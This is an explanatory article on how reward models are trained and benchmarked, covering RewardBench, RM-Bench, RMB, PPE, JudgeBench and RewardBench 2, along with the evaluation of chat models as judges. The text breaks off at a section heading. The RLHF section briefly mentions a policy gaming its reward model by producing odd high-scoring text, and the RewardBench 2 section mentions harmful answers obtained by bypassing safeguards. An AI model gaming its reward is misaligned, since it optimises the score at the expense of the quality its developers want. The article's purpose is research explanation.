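# How reward models are benchmarked, and what comparisons with frontier chat models show

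## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Its main use is in training, where an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards.

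Developers need reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a sum is correct, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. But people can usually say which of two such letters they prefer, and a reward model generalises from many of these choices to answers nobody has compared.

Since training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score, faults in the reward model can become faults in the policy. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks that test reward models on their own, before they are used to train a policy. The results often include general chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can rate answers on request. Small specialised models sometimes score higher than these chat models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranks a reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers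 inside a model) above Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were among the strongest chat models of that year. How useful such a ranking is depends on what people want from a reward model, and that follows from how the training works.

### From human choices to a trained policy

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. Supervised training on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers produced a starting policy that could follow instructions.

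The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and learned to give the chosen answer the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computing power and because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

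In the last step the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards answers that scored better than expected. A policy that pursues the score alone can end up producing odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly, so the objective also charges for distance from the starting point:

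maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y the policy's answer, r the score, π the policy, and π_ref a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

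Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current text November 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence. Instruction tuning comes first, and the sequence also includes a newer form of reinforcement learning that takes its rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Learned reward models cover much of what such checks cannot assess. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as examples.

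### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Take scores of 2.0 and 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73. The scores imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer.

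Training minimises the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all preference pairs. If the contractor did choose the first answer in the example, the loss is about 0.31. If the contractor chose the second, it is about 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 imply the same 73%, so a score has no meaning by itself, and the raw scores of two different reward models are not comparable. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.) The rule also assumes that every answer has one underlying strength and that human choices reflect it with some noise. This convenient simplification leaves no room for two groups of readers who consistently want different things.

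### Four types of reward model

The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained was a scalar reward model, a language model modified to return one number per answer. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small linear layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. The answer with the higher score is treated as the better one. Papers also call this type a classifier or a discriminative reward model. It includes the Skywork-Reward series, whose 8-billion-parameter model is at the top of the *RewardBench 2* table. Scoring takes little compute because the model processes each answer once and generates no text. The drawback, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, is that the model gives no reasons for its score.

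An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method Rafailov and colleagues developed to train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They began with the penalised objective given above. The optimal policy for that objective gives each answer exactly the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

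π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The rescaling term Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the difference between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss uses this difference, so the policy can learn from it without external scores.

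After training, the same log-ratio lets the policy serve as a reward model. Suppose DPO has made answer A four times as probable as it was under the reference model, and answer B twice as probable. A gets the higher reward, even if B is still more probable under the trained policy. The calculation requires both models, so Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, could test a DPO model only if its reference model was available.

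A chat-model judge is a general chat model prompted to compare or rate answers, with no further training for the task. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tried several ways of doing this. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the question and both answers, and the model writes a short assessment that ends in a fixed code for A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, the model marks each answer separately, and the marks are then compared. The prompt for either method can include a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Reward-model benchmarks include frontier chat models, the strongest available at a given time, as judges of this kind.

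A trained judge also writes out a verdict, often after some reasoning, but its developers have trained it to do so. According to *ConsistRM* (2026), RM-R1 first learned from high-quality examples of reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge earned one such reward for output in a valid format and another for marks that agreed with the median marks of several frontier models. Its free-form reasoning was not graded.

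The literature does not always distinguish these last two types by name. *RMGAP* (2026) lists general chat models such as Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 as "generative" reward models, the same term that other papers use for trained judges, and Lambert's textbook treats generative reward modelling and LLM-as-a-judge as one subject. The label therefore doesn't show whether a model was trained to judge, which is what matters most when comparing specialised models with general ones.

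### What the scores are for

PPO puts the heaviest demands on a reward model. Every score feeds into an update, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order, and the answers being scored change as the policy changes. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so an answer counts as good or bad relative to the others.

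DPO doesn't require scores, but it does require preference pairs, which a reward model can supply in place of human labelers. A common method is to sample several answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and keep the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Yang and colleagues describe a variant in which a single model both writes and judges the answers.

Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

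selected answer = the y_j with the largest r(x, y_j), for j = 1, …, N

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires enough compute to generate N answers for every prompt. An error in the reward model's ranking does harm only if it puts a poor answer first, because the other answers are discarded.

Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning responses. This is called rejection sampling, and Meta used it for Llama 2 and Llama 3. It overlaps with data filtering, where developers use a reward model to choose which examples enter a training set. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a judge with a written list of criteria helped select training examples for software-engineering agents. The agents improved on the test set, although the judge was not an expert programmer and only had to be good at checking.

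### Three things to measure

One way to evaluate a reward model is to measure how often it agrees with people. The test needs preference pairs that the model has not seen, and the usual metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses 16,038 such pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

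People often disagree about which response is better. The contractors who labeled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the preferences of the same labelers with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers outside the training group with 69.6%. On data like this, accuracy near 70% may be close to the best any model can achieve, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for some older preference test sets at between 60% and 70%. A gap of a few points between two models near that ceiling is weak evidence that one is better.

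Another approach uses answers that can be checked instead of people's preferences. The tester collects answers to problems that have a known solution, or code that comes with tests, and counts how often the reward model gives the correct answer the higher score. Here 100% is a sensible target. Malik and colleagues favour tests of accuracy because a benchmark built on people's preferences turns somebody's subjective taste into a goal for everyone else.

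But correctness is only part of quality. Frick and colleagues reasonably assume that an expert would always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, but this doesn't help in choosing between two right answers. Developers also tend to have the least need for a learned reward model on tasks with the clearest answer keys, because they can train a policy on those tasks with an automatic check. A high score on mathematics may still indicate careful judgement that carries over to other subjects, but the score alone can't establish this.

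A reward model is meant to help train a better policy. Frick and colleagues say the "ultimate test" is whether training with the reward model leads to a language model that performs well. Accuracy is an imperfect proxy for that result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that some scoring errors do no harm and a few speed up training.

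Measuring the aim directly is expensive because each reward model requires a full training run and an evaluation of the resulting policy. Frick and colleagues did this for a selection of reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for visitors to compare, but they consider the procedure far too expensive for routine use. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling but only 17 with PPO, partly because of cost and partly because they limited the PPO runs to reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

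Even a developer who could afford such runs would not get a score that reflects the reward model alone. The outcome also depends on the starting policy, the training prompts, the algorithm and the size of the penalty β, so a team with a different policy might rank the same reward models differently. A fixed set of labelled answers avoids these problems because anyone can run a new reward model on it without training a policy. Shang and colleagues say a main reason ranking accuracy remains the primary way to evaluate reward models is that it requires only preference labels.

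## How are the main benchmarks built and scored?

A reward-model benchmark consists of prompts, answers whose relative quality is already known, and a rule for turning a model's scores into a percentage. Benchmarks differ mainly in where the answers come from and who or what decides which is better. Most were built to address a weakness in earlier tests.

### Older test sets and RewardBench

Until 2024, researchers usually tested a reward model on preference pairs held back from training data. Common test sets included 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 9,000 from OpenAI's work on summarization, and 1,741 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The answer people had preferred counted as correct, so accuracy topped out at 60% to 70% because annotators disagreed with one another. Several newer training collections, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, had no test set.

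RewardBench (2024), by Lambert and colleagues, contains pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs, filtered from 5,123, according to the leaderboard text on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The pairs fall into four sections.

- Chat (358 pairs) uses answers from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chat models. The gap in quality is often large. In one subset GPT-4 Turbo's answers compete with those of Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters.
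- Chat Hard (456 pairs) includes 37 MT-Bench pairs with close ratings. The other 419 come from LLMBar, a collection built largely to fool chat-model judges. A typical rejected answer there is fluent but responds to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740 pairs) has 490 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that only sound dangerous, where the refusal is the wrong answer.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets working code against buggy code in six programming languages (984 pairs) and human-written mathematical solutions against incorrect ones from a language model (447 pairs).

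The mix of cases in a section affects what its score means. A reward model that always favoured refusals would still score 66% in Safety, because refusing is right in 490 of the 740 cases.

Each section score is the share of pairs the model gets right, except in Reasoning, which averages the mathematics and code scores even though the two sets differ in size. In sample results from the benchmark's documentation, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a model gets about 64% on code and 30% on mathematics, so its Reasoning score is 47%. It would be 53% if every pair counted equally.

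The paper's overall score also includes the older preference sets, as a fifth section called Prior Sets. Lambert and colleagues gave this section half weight because the data are noisy and the tasks poorly defined. The best model in their original table, ArmoRM, has section scores of 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3, plus 74.3 on Prior Sets:

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Leaving out the Prior Sets section would raise this score to 90.8, so two RewardBench scores are comparable only if both include that section or both omit it.

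### Four benchmarks from late 2024

Parts of RewardBench soon became too easy. By the time *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two benchmarks, the strongest model scored 97% on RewardBench's code and mathematics pairs. Many of RewardBench's other pairs matched a strong model's answer against a weak model's. A reward model can pick the better answer in such pairs from the strong model's writing style, without detecting the errors in the weaker answer.

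**RM-Bench** (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. The paper gives an example in which a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. The third makes the same mistake but is longer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it got the highest score, 4.66.

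To remove the difference in authorship, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both answers wherever they could. For chat prompts, they had it write a correct answer and then got it to insert factual errors, which human annotators checked. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers to each problem and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong. The exception is the 284 safety prompts that call for a refusal, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals but a model without safety training wrote the harmful answers, so authorship could still indicate which answer was correct.

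GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, giving three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The benchmark compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, making nine comparisons per prompt.

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
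|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are the averages of the cells with those labels. The distinction matters because a reward model that judged only by length and formatting would get all the easy comparisons right, all the hard ones wrong, and about half of the rest right. Its average would be near 50%, the same as random guessing, but its hard accuracy would be 0%. The benchmark has 529 mathematics, 441 safety, 228 code and 129 chat prompts, according to its statistics table, though the text gives 183 for chat.

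**RMB** covers a wider range of tasks and changes the form of the test. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that a few broad sections could hide a reward model's weak spots, and that choosing between two answers poorly imitates picking the best of many. They took about 3,200 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sorted them into 49 scenarios. Thirty-seven concern helpfulness, in tasks such as translation and role play, and 12 concern harmlessness, in areas such as privacy and self-harm. They dropped prompts that a weak model already handled well.

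Fourteen language models then answered the prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers. For each prompt GPT-4 first listed up to five features that a good answer should have, and then rated each answer from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Zhou and colleagues formed pairs from answers with different ratings but left out gaps of 2.5 points or more as too easy. This gave more than 17,000 pairs. They also built 3,786 lists, each with a winner and at least two lower-rated answers. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser:

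list accuracy = share of lists in which r(winner) > r(loser) for all losers

RMB's main weakness is that it scores reward models on their agreement with GPT-4's ratings, which only roughly match human judgement. When people compared 200 sampled pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's choice on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

**PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations) uses no AI judges. Frick and colleagues objected to labels from language models and to errors planted by designers, because neither resembles what a reward model encounters in training. Their benchmark has two parts.

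The first part contains the 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers by 20 models in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues removed conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, so the votes provide little information about safety. The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy and whether a reward model's choices rank the 20 chat models in the same order as people's votes do. The ranking test is less strict, because a reward model can be wrong about many single votes and still get the order right if its errors do not favour particular models.

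The second part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (following instructions). For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and the original test's checker marked them right or wrong. Frick and colleagues generally discarded prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. The remaining data resembles best-of-N sampling or a step of reinforcement learning, where a reward model has to distinguish between many similar answers from the same language model.

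The benchmark's main measure is a best-of-K curve. For each K from 1 to 32, it shows how often the answer the reward model scores highest among K random answers is correct. If 8 of the 32 answers to a prompt are right, the expected score at K = 1 is 25% whatever the reward model does. At K = 4, the sample has a 70% chance of containing a right answer, so even a perfect reward model could score no higher than that. At K = 32, a perfect reward model would always succeed. A real reward model's curve sometimes rises and then falls, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the model overrates. The benchmark reports both the peak of the curve and its end point.

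Comparing 32 answers is impractical for a chat-model judge, so Frick and colleagues added a simpler test with five pairs of answers per prompt, each containing one right answer and one wrong one. Tables that compare chat models with scalar reward models use accuracy on these pairs.

**JudgeBench** consists only of difficult questions with checkable answers. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that cannot reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This produced 350 pairs of right and wrong answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o-mini helped remove answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting.

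The same model writes both answers in a pair, so a judge gets little help from writing style, but that model is at a disadvantage when it is the judge. Tan and colleagues therefore built a second set, of 270 pairs, from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on the first set, which GPT-4o wrote, and 44.8% on its own. A JudgeBench score therefore needs to be labeled with the set it refers to.

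Chat-model judges can be swayed by the order of the answers, so each judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks a different answer each time, it gets no credit. A judge that guesses at random, independently each time, would score 25% on average, and one that always chooses the first answer would score 0%. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and random scores would give 50%. Tan and colleagues compare judges with a 50% baseline, which is too high for a judge that guesses independently each time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal answers, instead averages accuracy over the two orders, so both the random judge and the one that always chooses the first answer would get 50%.

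### RewardBench 2

Most of these benchmarks reuse prompts from public tests that developers also use to evaluate finished chat models. This saves work, but when a reward-model benchmark and a chat-model test share questions, their results may agree partly for that reason, which makes the agreement hard to interpret. Reuse also raises the risk that the questions appeared in the reward models' training data.

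For RewardBench 2, published in 2025, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations in the WildChat project. They checked the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations to make sure there was no overlap. Further checks reduced about 3,000 candidates to 1,865 prompts. The answers came from 20 language models, and people wrote some of them. Malik and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference website appears to list the paper as *RewardEval*, which is easily mistaken for a separate benchmark.

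In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Break the constraint | Programs, then people |
| Math | 183 | Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | Majority vote, then people |
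| Safety | 450 | Declines appropriately | Comply with the request | Language model with written rules, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the prompt | Address a slightly different prompt | People checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally valid answers | Several invalid answers | People |

Some wrong answers in Factuality contain mistakes that a model made unprompted, while others come from models instructed to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of groups on which the two models disagreed. Reward models were worse at spotting unprompted mistakes than deliberate ones, so a benchmark with only deliberate errors would have overstated their accuracy.

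Precise Instruction Following adds a constraint to a user's prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks whether each answer obeys it. A poor answer might obey the constraint while an excellent one breaks it, making it unclear which is better. To avoid such cases, Malik and colleagues took all four answers from the same model, removed the most extreme constraints, and confirmed by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the right answer.

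The Math questions came from users and had no official solutions. Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of several strong models and treated the most common result as correct. A small language model then marked the individual answers, because exact-match programs mishandle rounding, differing units and longer answers. The model also made mistakes, so people verified every item.

Safety uses prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline a request. The designers left out categories where people disagree about proper behaviour, such as subjective questions. Modern chat models rarely gave the harmful answers needed for comparison, so some came from models with weak safety training or from instructions meant to bypass safeguards. Malik and colleagues describe every item as having one answer that declines and three that comply. If so, a reward model that simply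 scored refusals higher would do very well here, though it would have been wrong on 250 pairs in the first RewardBench.

For Focus, a language model slightly altered each user's prompt, and answers to the altered prompts serve as the wrong answers to the original. One prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers, which might be good answers to other questions, discuss the effects on post-war diplomacy, the damage to the environment, and changes in American public opinion.

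### How the Ties score works

Some prompts have many right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should score them about equally. If it scored "red" much higher than the others, a policy trained with it would learn to say "red" every time.

The Ties score combines two tests. The reward model must score every valid answer above every invalid one. The gap between valid and invalid answers should also be wider than the spread among the valid ones:

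1. lowest valid score > highest invalid score
2. lowest valid score − highest invalid score > highest valid score − lowest valid score

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "violet" 4.4, and its highest score for an invalid colour is 3.2. It passes the first test because 4.4 is greater than 3.2. It also passes the second, because the gap of 1.2 between those two scores is larger than the spread of 0.6 among the valid colours. If "red" had received 8.0, the spread would be 3.6 and the model would fail the second test, although it would still rank every valid colour above every invalid one.

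Malik and colleagues describe the final score as a weighted combination of the two but don't give the weights. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the benchmark's code always has chat models rate answers in this domain one at a time because a prompt can have more than 20 answers.

### From domain scores to one number

The final RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts. The highest-ranked model in the original table scores 84.1, but would score about 88.7 if every prompt counted equally, because its best results are in the large Safety and Focus domains.

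Small domains also make the average less certain. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, a score near 50% on 160 of them has a standard error of about four points. For a model near the top of the table, the standard error of the final average is about one point, so a lead of a point or less could easily disappear with a different selection of prompts.

### The effect of four-way scoring

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. A large part of the drop comes from the scoring rather than from harder material, because a model has to place the right answer above three wrong answers on most of RewardBench 2, and above only one on RewardBench.

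If a model wins each comparison with probability p, and the three results are independent, it wins all three with probability p³. For a model that wins 90% of pairs this is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

A pairwise accuracy of 90% thus becomes a best-of-4 accuracy of 73%, even though the individual comparisons are no harder.

The three comparisons are not independent, because each one involves the right answer. If the reward model underrates that answer, it is likely to get several comparisons wrong at once. With random scores, for example, cubing the 50% accuracy on each comparison gives 12.5%, but the right answer comes first 25% of the time. A more realistic calculation draws the scores of right and wrong answers from two bell curves of equal width and uses the same right-answer score in all three comparisons.

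| Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 if comparisons are independent | Best-of-4 with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% |
| 95% | 86% | 88% |

Results from real models fit this explanation. Malik and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for 17 reward models they trained. Three did badly by design, because they learned from preference data with the labels reversed. The other 14 average 82.9 on RewardBench and 63.8 on RewardBench 2, a drop of 19 points. The bell-curve calculation turns a pairwise accuracy of 83% into about 66%, which accounts for 17 of the 19 points. Simple cubing predicts 57%, lower than the models scored.

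This check is rough because it applies one formula to an average over very different domains and treats Ties as if it were another four-way test. RMB allows a cleaner comparison because its pairs and lists come from the same pool of rated answers. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on RMB was also lower on lists than on pairs, by about 17.5 points on average.

Four-way scoring is still useful in practice because it leaves more room for improvement at the top and magnifies differences between good models. Pairwise accuracies of 90% and 95%, for example, become roughly 78% and 88% on the four-way scale. But the two scales are easy to confuse. Many leading models score around 40% on Precise Instruction Following, which corresponds to winning between 64% and 74% of pairwise comparisons but can be misread as worse than a coin toss.

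### Do the benchmarks agree?

Despite their different designs, the benchmarks gave closely correlated scores to the same group of 17 models. Malik and colleagues found correlations with RewardBench 2 of 0.97 for RewardBench, 0.96 for RM-Bench, 0.95 for PPE's correctness tests and 0.89 for PPE's human votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

These figures depend a lot on the three deliberately bad models, which score poorly on everything. Without them, RewardBench 2's correlation with RewardBench is about 0.90, and its correlation with the human votes falls to about 0.46. The second figure is uncertain because the remaining 14 models all score between 59.5% and 63.5% on the votes. Still, it suggests that among competent reward models, spotting errors and predicting people's votes are partly separate skills. Malik and colleagues also found that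 the two RewardBench versions agree less closely for models built by other teams, possibly because developers had tuned those models to the first version.

### Benchmarks for other settings

More specialised benchmarks have also appeared. Malik and colleagues list AgentRewardBench (2025) for web agents, RAG-RewardBench (2024) for answers that draw on retrieved documents, and PRMBench (2025) for individual steps in a chain of reasoning. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that M-RewardBench (2024) extends the original RewardBench to 23 languages. Yang and colleagues describe two benchmarks from 2026: Long-form RewardBench, for document-length answers, and Personalized RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can follow a particular user's criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports, and the tests in *RM-OPD*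 (2026) include 8,866 code items from Themis-CodeRewardBench (2026).

In late 2026, researchers still used the benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 for general-purpose comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) reports results on RewardBench 2, RMB and JudgeBench. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (November 2026) compares models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Not every paper runs the full benchmark. *RM-OPD* uses only the 633 Math and Safety prompts of RewardBench 2, so its result is not comparable with the six-domain average.

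## How is a chat model scored as a reward model?

A scalar reward model returns a number for each answer, and the evaluator only has to compare the numbers. Because a chat model returns text, the evaluator has to write instructions for it, decide how many answers to show it at once, and turn each reply into a verdict, even when the reply contains no clear one. These choices can change a chat model's score by several points, sometimes enough to determine whether it ranks above or below a small reward model.

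### From prompt to verdict

Most evaluators start from a published template. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines the verdicts of many judges, uses the pairwise format of MT-Bench but doesn't offer a tie. Each judge's reply should end with the letter of the better answer in double square brackets, and a program searches for it.

Replies are often longer and messier than the format allows, so the program tries several patterns. If none fits, it records the verdict as missing and ignores that judge for that pair. This works when many judges vote on the same pair, but a leaderboard that scores one judge at a time needs another rule. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 pairs right, gets 20 wrong, and gives unreadable replies for the other 10. Its accuracy is 70% if unreadable replies count as errors, 75% if they earn half credit, and 78% if the evaluator drops them.

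Refusals raise the same problem. Malik and colleagues note that the providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests in the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, but they don't report how many. In that domain, three of the four answers to each prompt comply with a request that a model should decline. Safety makes up one sixth of the final score, so a chat model that lost credit on 6% of the Safety items to blocked requests would lose one point overall. A scalar reward model running on the evaluator's own hardware has no such filter.

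### Which answer comes first

Chat models can favour an answer because of its position. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that human raters considered equally good. Each model had to choose a winner from each pair in both orders, which gave 672 verdicts. A model that ignored position would have chosen the first translation about 336 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 385 times and Qwen3-Next-80B 309 times, while two other models showed almost no bias. Because the direction and size of the bias differ between models, an evaluator can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

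Letting the models declare a tie reduced the problem. Gemini declared 253 ties, and its surplus of verdicts for the first translation fell from 98 to 21. But the number of ties depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Gemini's tie rates were 12%, 21% and 38% with three prompts that asked for much the same comparison.

In most reward-model benchmarks, every pair has a better answer, so a tie can't be correct. Evaluators usually force a choice and handle the effect of answer order separately. The method that needs the fewest calls to the judge is to shuffle the answers and ask once, as Frick and colleagues did for PPE. Shuffling stops position bias from consistently helping the right answer, although the judge's bias still causes errors.

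The alternative is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. The score then depends on how contradictory verdicts are counted. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 60% of pairs and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 40%. With one query in random order, it scores 80% on average, because half of its position-based choices are right. Averaging over both orders also gives 80%. Under JudgeBench's rule, which gives no credit if the two verdicts differ, it scores 60%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* omits the second query because it doubles the number of calls.

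Some specialised reward models read both answers together and can have the same bias. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained such a model, which outputs a single number p for how much better the first answer is. They ran it in both orders and combined the results:

gap between A and B = (p(A, B) − p(B, A)) / 2

If the true gap is d and the model always adds c in favour of the first answer, the two outputs are d + c and −d + c. Subtracting the second from the first removes c and leaves 2d, which is halved to get d.

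### Ranking four answers or rating each one

Malik and colleagues tested chat models on RewardBench 2's four-answer prompts in two ways. In the ranking protocol, the model sees all four answers at once and picks the best. In the rating protocol, the model sees one answer at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest rating wins. Rating takes four calls instead of one. It removes the effect of order because the answers never appear together, but it often produces ties for first place, which receive partial credit under the scoring rule.

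| Rating of the right answer | Ratings of the wrong answers | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7, 6, 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 9, 6, 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9, 9, 4 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 9, 6, 4 | 0 |

The credit equals the chance that a random tie-break picks the right answer. A model that rated every answer 9 would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing.

Malik and colleagues report each model's result from whichever protocol scored it higher, because there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge. Their table can therefore contain a ranking result for one chat model and a rating result for another. This also favours chat models slightly, since the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. If both protocols were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of one point, the higher score would be about half a point too high on average. The real effect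 is probably smaller because both protocols use the same prompts.

### Why coarse ratings cost points

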